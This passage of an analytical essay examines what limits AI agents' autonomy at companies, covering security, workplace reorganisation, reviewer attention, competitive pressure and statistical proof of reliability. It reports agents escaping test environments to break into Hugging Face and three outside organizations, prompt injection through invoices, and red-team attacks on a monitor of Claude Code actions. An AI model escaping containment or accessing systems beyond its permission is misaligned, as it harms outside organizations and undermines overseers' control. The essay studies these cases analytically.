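The theft is therefore weak evidence that companies give agents too much freedom to make decisions, but better evidence about what they let agents access. The most a company can lose through a hijacked tool depends on everything the tool can reach, which may be far more than its job requires. The owner of an assistant that helps engineers with routine work may never have thought of it as a route to billions of dollars. Binance responded partly by removing access. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that the company rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials linked to the affected engineers.

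### Agents that left their test environments

Sometimes the agent itself breaks into other systems. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent got out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies disclosed the incidents.

Nobody had given these agents permission to enter other organizations' systems. Withholding a password limits an agent only if it can't find another way in, and models have become very good at finding security flaws. A company may therefore have to restrict a more capable agent more tightly than a weaker one. That would count against the capability view, under which better models should get more freedom.

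The European Commission's AI Office thought OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures were insufficient and asked both companies for more information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission was still assessing the replies as of December 6. It could open formal investigations this month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

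The Commission may not have the power to act. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, and some argue that its research exemption applies to such tests. Even if the Commission wins, the case concerns how developers contain models during tests, so it won't directly change what an ordinary company lets its agents do.

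### Websites that turn agents away

Even if an agent's user and employer give it all the access they have, a website can still block it. Amazon has tried to block agents in court and with technology, and the technology has worked better so far.

On August 4, 2026, a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, threw out the March order that had barred the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser from customers' Amazon accounts. US hacking law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorization, so the court had to decide who was accessing Amazon's. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains how the assistant works:

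- The browser runs on the customer's own computer and loads Amazon's page like any other browser.
- The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next.
- Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

The court concluded that the customer is the one who accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. A similar claim under California law failed for the same reason. The EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision as legally and technically correct. But the reasoning depends on the assistant's design, so an agent that visits websites from its developer's servers might not get the same protection.

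The appeals court left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case is back in the lower court, where Amazon filed a new version of its complaint on September 21. The new complaint relies more on contract law because the appeals court left Amazon free to set rules for its site in its terms of service. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

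Amazon blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, in September without waiting for a court ruling. Meta had refused to remove Amazon from the stores where Muse could shop, so Amazon began showing Muse's users a message that an unauthorized agent was breaking Amazon's rules. Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

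Security only partly explains Amazon's objections to Meta's agent, Muse. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, although Meta says the agent can't see passwords. But Amazon also objected that agents skip its personalized recommendations, and SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested during the Perplexity dispute that Amazon could lose tens of billions of dollars in advertising if people stopped looking at its pages. Amazon's own agent, Buy for Me, shops on other companies' websites, and in early 2026 some small retailers complained that they had never agreed to take part. If security were Amazon's only concern, it should be willing to allow an agent that identifies itself and demonstrably can't read passwords.

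### Is insecurity a limit of capability or of willingness?

An agent that follows instructions in a stranger's invoice is bad at processing invoices. We would call a clerk who did the same incompetent, and we wouldn't call an employer overcautious for keeping that clerk away from the bank account. Reliability includes performance in hostile conditions, so on this argument insecurity lowers *C*, the level of autonomy the agent can handle. Companies should then give agents more access as they get better at resisting attacks. Anthropic did something like this in August, when it published its test results and made auto mode the default.

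The argument that willingness is the limit starts from how employers treat people. Criminals often fool employees, and Verizon's 2025 data breach report found that about 60% of breaches involved a human element, such as a stolen password or someone falling for a trick. Employers respond with training and spending limits, but they still let their staff read email. A company that gives a person access but refuses it to an agent that is harder to fool holds the agent to a stricter standard. It may do so for years, because no number of failed attacks can prove that the next one will fail.

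It can be reasonable to hold agents to a stricter standard than people, though. A trick that fools one copy of an agent will probably work on thousands of others, which is less true of human clerks. An agent can also do a lot of damage before anyone notices, as Knight Capital's trading software did.

The capability argument is probably stronger today for agents that read material from strangers, because the weakness is real and independent experts don't think anyone has fixed it. But the argument can't explain why a company would also deny an agent access to harmless internal files when no outsider can write to the agent. It also doesn't explain much of Amazon's behavior. If Amazon wants people to see its advertisements, it won't let Muse back into its store just because Muse becomes more secure.

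## How much does reorganizing work slow delegation?

A company may get little use out of a reliable invoice agent even if the agent has a secure login and the company is willing to let it work alone. Half the purchase orders may sit in one employee's inbox, and nobody may have written down which budget pays for what. Until the company reorganizes this work, the agent will keep stopping to ask for what it needs. On one influential view, this kind of reorganization will determine how fast AI spreads.

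### From a new model to a changed workplace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which took decades to change nearly everything. They distinguish four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process in which organizations, laws and habits change to make good use of it.

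Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of a new language model, a legal research tool built on it, and widespread adoption of the tool by law firms. A developer might release the model and the tool in the same year, but firms may then need several more years to change how they train junior lawyers and bill clients.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the later stages to be slowest where errors can do serious harm. Most of the software they examined for predicting things like criminal behavior or medical emergencies still used simple, decades-old statistical methods. One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors a large number of false alarms. This example also fits the view that capability is the limit, since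 hospitals would have been right to adopt such an unreliable tool slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many limits on an AI system lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Few people would dispute that, but how long the outside changes will take is controversial. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) stood by the normal-technology framework unless something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern. Even then, he expected that no single lab breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work.

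### Electric motors in factories built for steam

The main precedent is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but at the end of the century electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories. Their share took about two more decades to reach half.

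In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft that ran along the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand where the shaft could reach them, and they all stopped if it broke. The first owners to electrify often replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor, because they could then build on a single floor and arrange the machines in the order the work required. David linked about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the spread of these motors.

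Factory owners had good reasons to wait before switching to electric motors. Electricity was getting cheaper, and many owners had sound buildings that would have cost more to replace than the motors would have saved. Growing industries switched sooner because they were building new plants anyway. Architects and engineers also had to learn by trial and error how to design a good electric factory.

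Many companies today may be using agents the way factories used that first big motor, without reorganizing the work. If an agent drafts a report but three managers still read it, comment on it and sign it, the company saves only the time a person would have spent writing the draft.

### Can software skip the wait?

Agents don't need new buildings, so they can spread much faster than electric motors did. Anthropic reported this year that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters went from hardly using Codex to relying on it within months. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that even if AI's early effects are gradual, that doesn't mean AI will keep behaving like past technologies.

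Agents can also do some of the reorganizing, which electric motors could not. For example, an agent can write a manual from old emails or build a program that connects two departments' records. If that works well, the slowest stage could speed up as models improve, and the history of electricity would be a poor guide to how long reorganizing will take.

But some of what an agent needs to know isn't in any file. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. One respondent said the biggest obstacle was probably the "cold start problem". They knew a lot about how the team's code worked that Claude didn't, and doing the job was quicker than explaining it all. A brilliant new employee would have the same problem, so it isn't quite a lack of ability, nor is it a refusal to delegate.

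Writing such knowledge down takes time, which larger companies recover sooner. Suppose it takes 40 hours to document which budget pays for what, and this saves the clerk two minutes on each invoice. A company with 300 invoices a month recovers the time in four months. A company with 30 needs more than three years, and by then the budgets will probably have changed.

### What 58 companies reported

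Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude. People at these companies often said that the most valuable uses involved reorganizing jobs and workplaces around AI. One way to do this, described in *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks* (Cawley, 2026), was to move people toward work that AI can't yet do.

虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese article about the interviews, gives examples of agents helping people reorganize their own work. At law firms where AI now drafts some documents, junior lawyers review the drafts with senior ones to develop the judgment they used to get from drafting. A chemical plant's quality inspector with no programming experience built a program to monitor filtration rates.

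Reorganizing a whole company is harder, partly because employees may not want to reveal what they have delegated. One executive found that staff were hiding that AI saved them ten hours a week, because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. Employees had little to gain from honesty, since only 7% of the uses with a clear benefit directly helped them, while 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs. Some supervisors also used AI-generated reports on workload and errors to question people as soon as they slowed down. An employer can't redesign a job around an agent it doesn't know about. If employees hide what they delegate, some agents also have more autonomy than managers believe.

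Delegation can also save one person time while taking up more of their colleagues' time. Interviewees described "Claude grenades", such as seven pages of AI-written instructions that an enthusiast sends to the IT team. The sender may spend seconds on a message that takes each reader more than ten minutes to understand. If 40 people each spend ten minutes on it, the company loses nearly seven hours.

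Maintenance is another obstacle. Software may now be cheap to build, but someone still has to fix it when it breaks. The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruiting dashboard with AI, but dropped the idea after working out what it would cost.

Employers are also changing their workforces slowly. Two-thirds of the companies had reduced hiring because of AI, but only two companies had eliminated jobs and laid people off because of automation. If a department shrinks only when people leave, and 15% leave each year, it takes a little over four years to halve. Where employees keep their old tasks until they leave, delegation could be just as slow, however good the agents are.

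Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers chose companies for variety and didn't try to make the sample representative. All the companies were already Anthropic customers, so the interviews can't show how many companies refuse to use agents at all.

### Agents that wait for people

Anthropic has gone further than most companies in reorganizing around agents. Wilmers and colleagues studied its workforce and reported in October 2026 that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. In the research organization the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary. These figures cover only agents that employees direct themselves, not fully autonomous ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*.

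Yet about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for a person, according to *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). At that rate, an agent that takes ten hours to finish a job works for two of them and waits for eight. Doubling the model's speed would cut the total to nine hours, while getting answers from people twice as fast would cut it to six.

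Agents can write more than employees have time to read. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) reports that, at 250 words a minute, a person would need 12 hours to read a week of their agents' output in marketing, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

Employees increasingly manage agents instead of following each one's work. The share of interactive sessions spent on this "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. One engineer complained that agents ask for help just as urgently with trivial problems as with serious ones. Someone built an agent to sort these requests. The company also discourages work in unrecorded meetings and private messages, presumably in part because agents can't see it.

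The 80% figure may exaggerate the problem. An idle agent costs very little, unlike an idle employee, and someone may leave a session waiting because the task isn't urgent. Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

People can't have read all this output, but there is no clear sign that quality suffered. The researchers compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, and found that the adopters began producing much more code. Engineers deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than code written by people. However, early adopters may have differed from the other engineers, and counts of deletions and reversals leave out mistakes that nobody noticed.

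### Attention as a third limit

Suppose a manager has ten hours a week to review agents' work and each task takes half an hour to review. The manager's time then limits the agents to 20 tasks a week, even if they could do 200 and the company would let them.

One way to identify this limit is to ask what would happen if the company hired a second reviewer. If reviewers' attention is scarce, the agents will complete about twice as many tasks with the same model and the same rules. If the agents can't do the work, the second reviewer will mostly find more bad work. If the company forbids the work, the second reviewer will have nothing extra to review.

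The earlier model, in which granted autonomy is the lower of *C* and *P*, describes how independently an agent works on a given task. People's attention limits how many tasks they can delegate at that level of autonomy. A company could therefore permit a lot of autonomy and still have agents do only a small part of its work.

This limit depends partly on the other two. A more reliable agent needs less supervision, and if each review took three minutes instead of 30, the manager could review all 200 tasks. The manager could also choose to leave some tasks unreviewed. But even a faultless agent needs someone to decide what it should do.

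Having little time to check work can also lead people to give agents more autonomy. A five-minute review at $60 an hour costs $5 in wages. If the reviewer could have used those five minutes to start another agent on a job worth $50, the review costs the company $50. In the earlier example of a $1,000 error, the company should then stop checking once the agent is about 94% reliable, instead of 99.4%. The busiest users may therefore be the first to let agents work unchecked, even if they trust agents no more than other users do.

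### Adoption outside AI companies

Individuals have taken up AI much faster than businesses have reorganized around it. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 Elon University poll in which 65% of US adults said they had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. More than half of large businesses did, as we would expect if reorganizing has fixed costs.

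The US figures depend heavily on what the survey asks. The Census Bureau used to ask businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and by the fall of 2025 about 10% said yes. It then began asking whether they used AI in any business function, and the share rose to roughly 17%. Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026) also reports a sharp increase after the change. These surveys count a company as a user whether it has one chatbot subscription or a hundred agents, so the figures are little help in measuring autonomy.

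The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) combined surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations with official employment records. Chatbots saved their users about 3% of their working time and had no measurable effect on their earnings or hours. When employers encouraged the use of chatbots, 83% of workers used them, compared with 47% otherwise. Employers who encourage chatbot use may differ from the rest in other ways, and the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before capable agents were available. But the difference suggests that some of the delay in delegation comes from managers who haven't organized it, rather than from workers who object.

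Anthropic has also compared actual use of Claude with an estimate of how many tasks language models could make much faster. The estimate was 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs and 90% in office administration, and actual use was far lower. The gap doesn't measure how much autonomy people are withholding, because a model can speed up a task without being able to do it alone.

Anthropic's workforce is far from typical. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who use AI at work about the tasks it suits best. Among them, 59% of Anthropic's staff said such a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of US adults. The company also tripled in size in a year, so like the growing industries that electrified first, it could design many jobs around the new technology from the start. Anthropic sells the agents, so it has an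 interest in presenting people, rather than its models, as the bottleneck.

Its experience is therefore better evidence of what limits delegation once a company has removed most other obstacles than of how soon other employers will remove them. A hospital or an old manufacturer with a few agents probably has enough people to answer the agents' questions. For now, scattered records, unwritten rules and employees with no reason to say what they have automated are more likely to hold it back.

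## Does competition push organizations to delegate anyway?

A company can take years to reorganize around agents only if its competitors are just as slow. If a rival reorganizes first and charges half as much, the company may have to give agents more freedom even if its managers don't trust them. If this happens often, people's reluctance will limit agents' autonomy only temporarily.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, tells a deliberately speculative story of how competition could push organizations to delegate. At first people check an AI's work carefully. After months or years in which they never need to correct it, they stop "in the name of efficiency", and companies and countries that keep checking lose to those that stop. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind, perhaps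 until they can't compete at all. They add that employers face payroll taxes and labor laws when they hire people but few equivalent costs when they use AI. Both papers make predictions and don't measure whether this is happening.

The argument has four steps:

- Delegating more gives an organization an advantage, such as lower costs or faster decisions.
- Its rivals can see the advantage and copy it.
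- Those that don't copy it lose customers or, in a war, battles.
- Cautious organizations therefore shrink, permissive ones grow, and average willingness to delegate rises.

Competition can increase delegation even if no company changes its mind about it. Suppose cautious and permissive companies each have half of an industry's sales, and the permissive ones grow 10% faster every year. After ten years, the permissive companies would have 72% of sales. If they grew only 2% faster, they would have 55%, so the argument depends heavily on the size of the advantage.

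Competition raises the level of autonomy people allow (*P*) but not the level agents can handle (*C*), so it can push companies to delegate too much.

### Two firms that would both rather wait

Suppose two accounting firms each make $1 million a year while a person reviews everything their agents do. A firm that drops the review can cut its prices. If only one firm does so, it takes business worth $400,000 in profit from the other, but it pays $200,000 a year for errors a reviewer would have caught. If both drop it, neither gains customers and both pay for the errors.

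| | Firm B keeps the review | Firm B drops the review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps the review | A earns $1.0 million, B earns $1.0 million | A earns $0.6 million, B earns $1.2 million |
| Firm A drops the review | A earns $1.2 million, B earns $0.6 million | A earns $0.8 million, B earns $0.8 million |

Each firm makes $200,000 more by dropping the review, whatever the other does. Both therefore drop it and earn $800,000 each, although each would earn $1 million if both kept it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

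Liability can change the result. Suppose each firm's unreviewed errors do $500,000 of harm a year, of which customers bear $300,000. If the law makes the firm pay for all of it, a firm that drops the review alone earns $900,000, less than the $1 million it would earn by keeping it. If its rival has already dropped the review, the firm earns $600,000 by keeping it and $500,000 by dropping it too. Both firms now keep their reviewers, even though neither has become more cautious. A firm does better by keeping the review whenever its errors would cost it more than $400,000 a year, the value of the business at stake.

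A more reliable agent would also end the dilemma, because if errors cost almost nothing, the firms would lose almost nothing when both delegate. The table leaves out customers, who get lower prices, so the best outcome for the two firms may not be the best for everyone.

The firms could agree to keep the review, but each would profit from secretly breaking the agreement. They could enforce it only if each could see what the other was doing. That is difficult when some managers don't know what their own staff have delegated, as Anthropic found in interviews.

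### Would people let this happen?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would not necessarily notice this and work together to stop it, because companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence governments and public opinion.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. In them, society moves toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which would be unusual in the history of technology. The dockworkers' contract and Illinois's ban on AI therapy are early examples of such opposition. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* answers this kind of objection by arguing that people tend to consider one system at a time. For example, they expect the state to regulate the economy but forget that the state, too, would come to rely less on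 people.

A company's owners can also delegate decisions without giving up control. They can let agents do all the purchasing and still keep the profits and the right to switch the agents off. Checking every order is slow, which puts the company at a competitive disadvantage, but having an off switch is almost no disadvantage until someone uses it. The switch would be less useful, though, if the company could no longer operate without the agents or nobody understood what they were doing.

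### Maven and the strike on Minab

Armed forces should feel the most pressure to delegate for speed, because the slower side can lose lives and territory. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will inevitably conclude that faster and possibly cheaper AI should replace human operators. It also suggests that each country might do best to insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons.

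The US military uses Maven, a system from the company Palantir, to help find and choose targets. Newsweek reported in November that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds, so 20 teams splitting the targets and working around the clock would have had about 29 minutes to review each one. But planners may have chosen many of the targets before the war, which would have left much more time for review.

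On that first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab, killing at least 123 children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths in total and grounds to believe that the US strike was a war crime (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). The Pentagon opened an investigation in March, and members of Congress demanded its findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The Pentagon still hadn't released them by late November.

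AI's role in the strike on an Iranian school remains in dispute. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the investigation who blamed old intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, has a headline that goes too far, since AI was only one of several causes the officials named. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a person made the final decision.

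These accounts could all be largely true. Maven may have recommended the target based on old data, and a person may have approved it without the time or information to notice that it was a school. That person would formally be an approver (L4), but the approval would have been little safeguard, as with Anthropic's testers who clicked through a dangerous command.

Even if Bloomberg is right, Minab is weak evidence that competition forced the military to delegate. A school doesn't move, so commanders might have lost little by checking for another hour, unless they needed to hit everything before Iran could react. The military also had fewer people to do the checking, because of cuts that no enemy had forced. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had removed senior military lawyers and abolished teams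 meant to limit harm to civilians.

### US policy on human judgment

Competition is easier to see in US policy. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons since January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in First Amendment Watch). It doesn't require a person to approve every strike, and it may not apply to software that only recommends targets, because it covers weapons. Tan (2026) adds in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

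On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. The memorandum doesn't abandon human authority, since it also tells the Pentagon to adopt AI that respects the chain of command.

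Under one provision of Trump's national security AI memo, agencies must end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. A supplier that insists on human review could therefore lose its contract to one that doesn't. The government's suppliers would then be more permissive on average, even if no company changed its policies.

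The Pentagon is also reorganizing around autonomous weapons. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30 (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

Some members of Congress are pushing back. Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would protect troops and allies if a new directive shortened testing. The Senate's defense bill would ban using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon and would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" in planning attacks. But the bill doesn't explain what that judgment would involve, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

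Rivalry with China is one reason for the push for speed, but that rivalry began before 2026. The policy changed after a new administration took office, so much of the change probably comes from new attitudes rather than from competition weakening old ones.

### Do companies that delegate more pull ahead?

If the argument holds for business, companies that delegate more should be growing faster or earning more. There is little evidence of this so far. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026), and more than 80% reported that AI had had no effect on their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years, though executives expected gains over the next three. The survey covered all uses of AI and mostly describes a time before capable agents, so it can't rule out large gains for the few companies that delegate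 most.

Early adopters can fall behind for a while. McElheran and colleagues (2025) studied US manufacturers that adopted AI before 2022 and found that productivity typically dropped before it improved. Cautious rivals could do better during that period, and an early adopter with little cash might go out of business before it benefits.

Financial trading is the clearest case of competition rewarding speed, because a firm whose staff approve each order can't keep up with software. Knight Capital's trading loss in 2012 nearly destroyed the company, and Getco, a competing high-speed trading firm, took it over the following year. Competition removed a careless company, but the rest of the industry continued to let software trade.

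### Companies that took work back

Other companies have pulled back after delegating too much. In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said focusing on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human. Competition seems to have favored caution here, since Klarna worried about how customers saw the company. But Klarna pulled back only partly, and it kept the assistant.

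Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer calls. It reversed the decision the next month and admitted it had been wrong to think it didn't need those employees. Their union said calls had been increasing.

Zillow, a US property website, is a better example of competition leading to over-delegation. It bought thousands of homes to resell, using software to estimate what they were worth. The software wasn't an AI agent in the modern sense, but The Wall Street Journal reported that Zillow limited how much its own pricing experts could question the estimates while it was trying to catch up with its rival Opendoor in 2021. Zillow paid too much for many homes, wrote off about $300 million in one quarter, and closed the business that November.

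These cases became famous because something went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often companies withdraw agents. Withdrawing agents may also become harder. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to stop training people for work they think AI will soon do. Klarna could still hire experienced customer service staff, but a law firm that stopped training junior lawyers ten years ago would struggle to find senior ones.

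### When caution wins customers

Competition can also make a technology safer. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Airlines that neglected safety could lose their reputation or go out of business. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie, Scotland, exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich mainly dispute Hendrycks's claim that competition will produce selfish AI systems, but the airline example is also relevant to how much companies delegate. More recently, the robotaxi company Cruise closed after its accident, while Waymo, which was more careful, expanded.

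In the accounting firm example, suppose many customers want a person to review the work. A firm that drops the review might then attract only $100,000 of extra business, less than the $200,000 it pays for errors. Both firms would keep the review without any change in the law. Insurers could have the same effect by charging more for unreviewed work.

But customers can reward caution only if they can see it. Passengers hear about plane crashes, whereas someone who pays a firm to prepare a tax return usually can't tell whether an accountant reviewed it. A cautious firm then pays for the review and gets no credit for it. Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a reactor losing its coolant, whereas AI can cause harm in too many ways to list in advance.

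A rule that binds every competitor works regardless of what customers can see. Because every large airliner must have two pilots, no airline loses business by paying for the second one, and the rule has survived decades of fierce competition on price. Countries at war have no regulator above them that could enforce a similar rule.

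## Can capability and willingness be separated?

A firm might stop reviewing its agents' work because a rival did. Outsiders can't tell whether the firm is just copying the rival, in which case competition has made it more willing to delegate, or has learned something about reliability by noticing that the rival's agents rarely make expensive mistakes.

In the earlier model, granted autonomy is the lower of *C*, the level an agent can handle, and *P*, the level people allow. *C* and *P* affect each other, although the model treats them as separate, and sometimes people have to raise *P* before anyone can measure *C*.

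### Reluctance can be a response to errors

In the invoice example, if a company raises its limit from $500 to $5,000 because a new model makes a tenth as many errors, it has increased *P* without changing its attitude.

We can isolate a company's attitude by describing its willingness as a rule for how much autonomy it would grant at each error rate. The table compares three companies with the same costs. For each, a review costs $5 and catches 80% of errors. One company minimizes its costs, one wants a tenfold safety margin, and one never changes its limit on autonomy.

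| Agent's error rate | Cost-minimizing company | Cautious company | Inflexible company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 80 | $500 | $50 | $500 |
| 1 in 800 | $5,000 | $500 | $500 |
| 1 in 8,000 | $50,000 | $5,000 | $500 |

The cautious company always grants less autonomy than its costs justify, but its limit rises as fast as the cost-minimizing company's. Only the inflexible company fits the willingness view over the long run. But with the weakest agent, nobody could tell the inflexible company from the cost-minimizing one.

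People also respond to how often they believe an AI makes mistakes, which may differ from how often it does. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The researchers scripted its answers, so they knew how accurate it was at each task. People decided whether to accept an answer mainly by how accurate they thought the AI was, and they revised that belief about half as much as they should have under probability theory. If the evidence justified raising an estimate from 80% to 90%, they would raise it to about 85%. Beliefs also carried over between tasks. People who rated the AI 10 points higher after one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, even though its accuracy had changed.

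Employers who learn as slowly as people did in the experiment would underuse a much better agent for a while. This would look like distrust but fade with experience. The experiment involved accepting single answers rather than letting an agent act, so the delay at work could be shorter or longer.

Some people's reluctance to give AI autonomy has little to do with its errors. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) asked 448 Microsoft developers where they did and didn't want AI in their work, and classified 1,535 answers by the most autonomy the developer would accept. In 74% of the answers, the developer wanted at least to approve the AI's work before it took effect. Developers who identified more strongly with a task accepted slightly less autonomy. A better model wouldn't remove the objection of one developer, who wanted to keep some of the programming simply because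 it was fun and enjoyed "the challenges of solving problems".

Other answers mix capability and willingness. One developer would happily let AI take over code review "if it's capable", but would still require a person to review the result.

### Permission can make an agent better

An invoice agent that can't see supplier records can't check whether a supplier's new bank details are genuine. If the company withholds the records for security reasons, it also makes the agent worse at spotting forged invoices. Refusing access can therefore reduce *C* as well as *P*.

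Anthropic found something similar when Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the automated check that reviews Claude Code's actions in auto mode. Anthropic improved the check mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

Agents also improve because developers see how they fail in real use. Waymo's robotaxis drive millions of miles a week, so they regularly encounter events that any one driver rarely sees, such as another vehicle running a red light in front of them.

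An early ban can produce evidence that seems to justify it. Suppose every country bans agents from one job for ten years but allows them in a similar one. Developers will learn much less about the banned job, so agents will probably be worse at it. Someone who tested the agents at the end of the ban could conclude that capability was the limit, although the ban had caused much of the difference. A ban in one country has a weaker effect, because developers can learn from customers elsewhere.

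### The rule of three

Even if an agent is good enough, its owner may be unable to show it without using it a great deal. Suppose it fails each task with probability *r*, independently of the others. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a clean record is good evidence that the failure rate is lower than *r*. The 95% upper bound is therefore the value of *r* that solves

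*(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05*, or equivalently *n* ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *r*, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, so the bound is about 3/*n*, the figure used in earlier examples. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tasks without a failure, which is more than eight years' work for a company that processes 300 invoices a month.

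A good agent can easily fail this test. An agent that makes one error in every 20,000 tasks, on average, is twice as reliable as it needs to be, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 tasks without an error. If it made one error, the company would need about 47,000 tasks in total to reach the same conclusion.

Model upgrades make it even harder to show that an agent's error rate is low. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) recommends that organizations retest an agent after every upgrade and check that it still stays within its authority. If the model changes every six months and the count of invoices restarts each time, the company sees only 1,800 invoices per version, so it can never show an error rate below one in 600.

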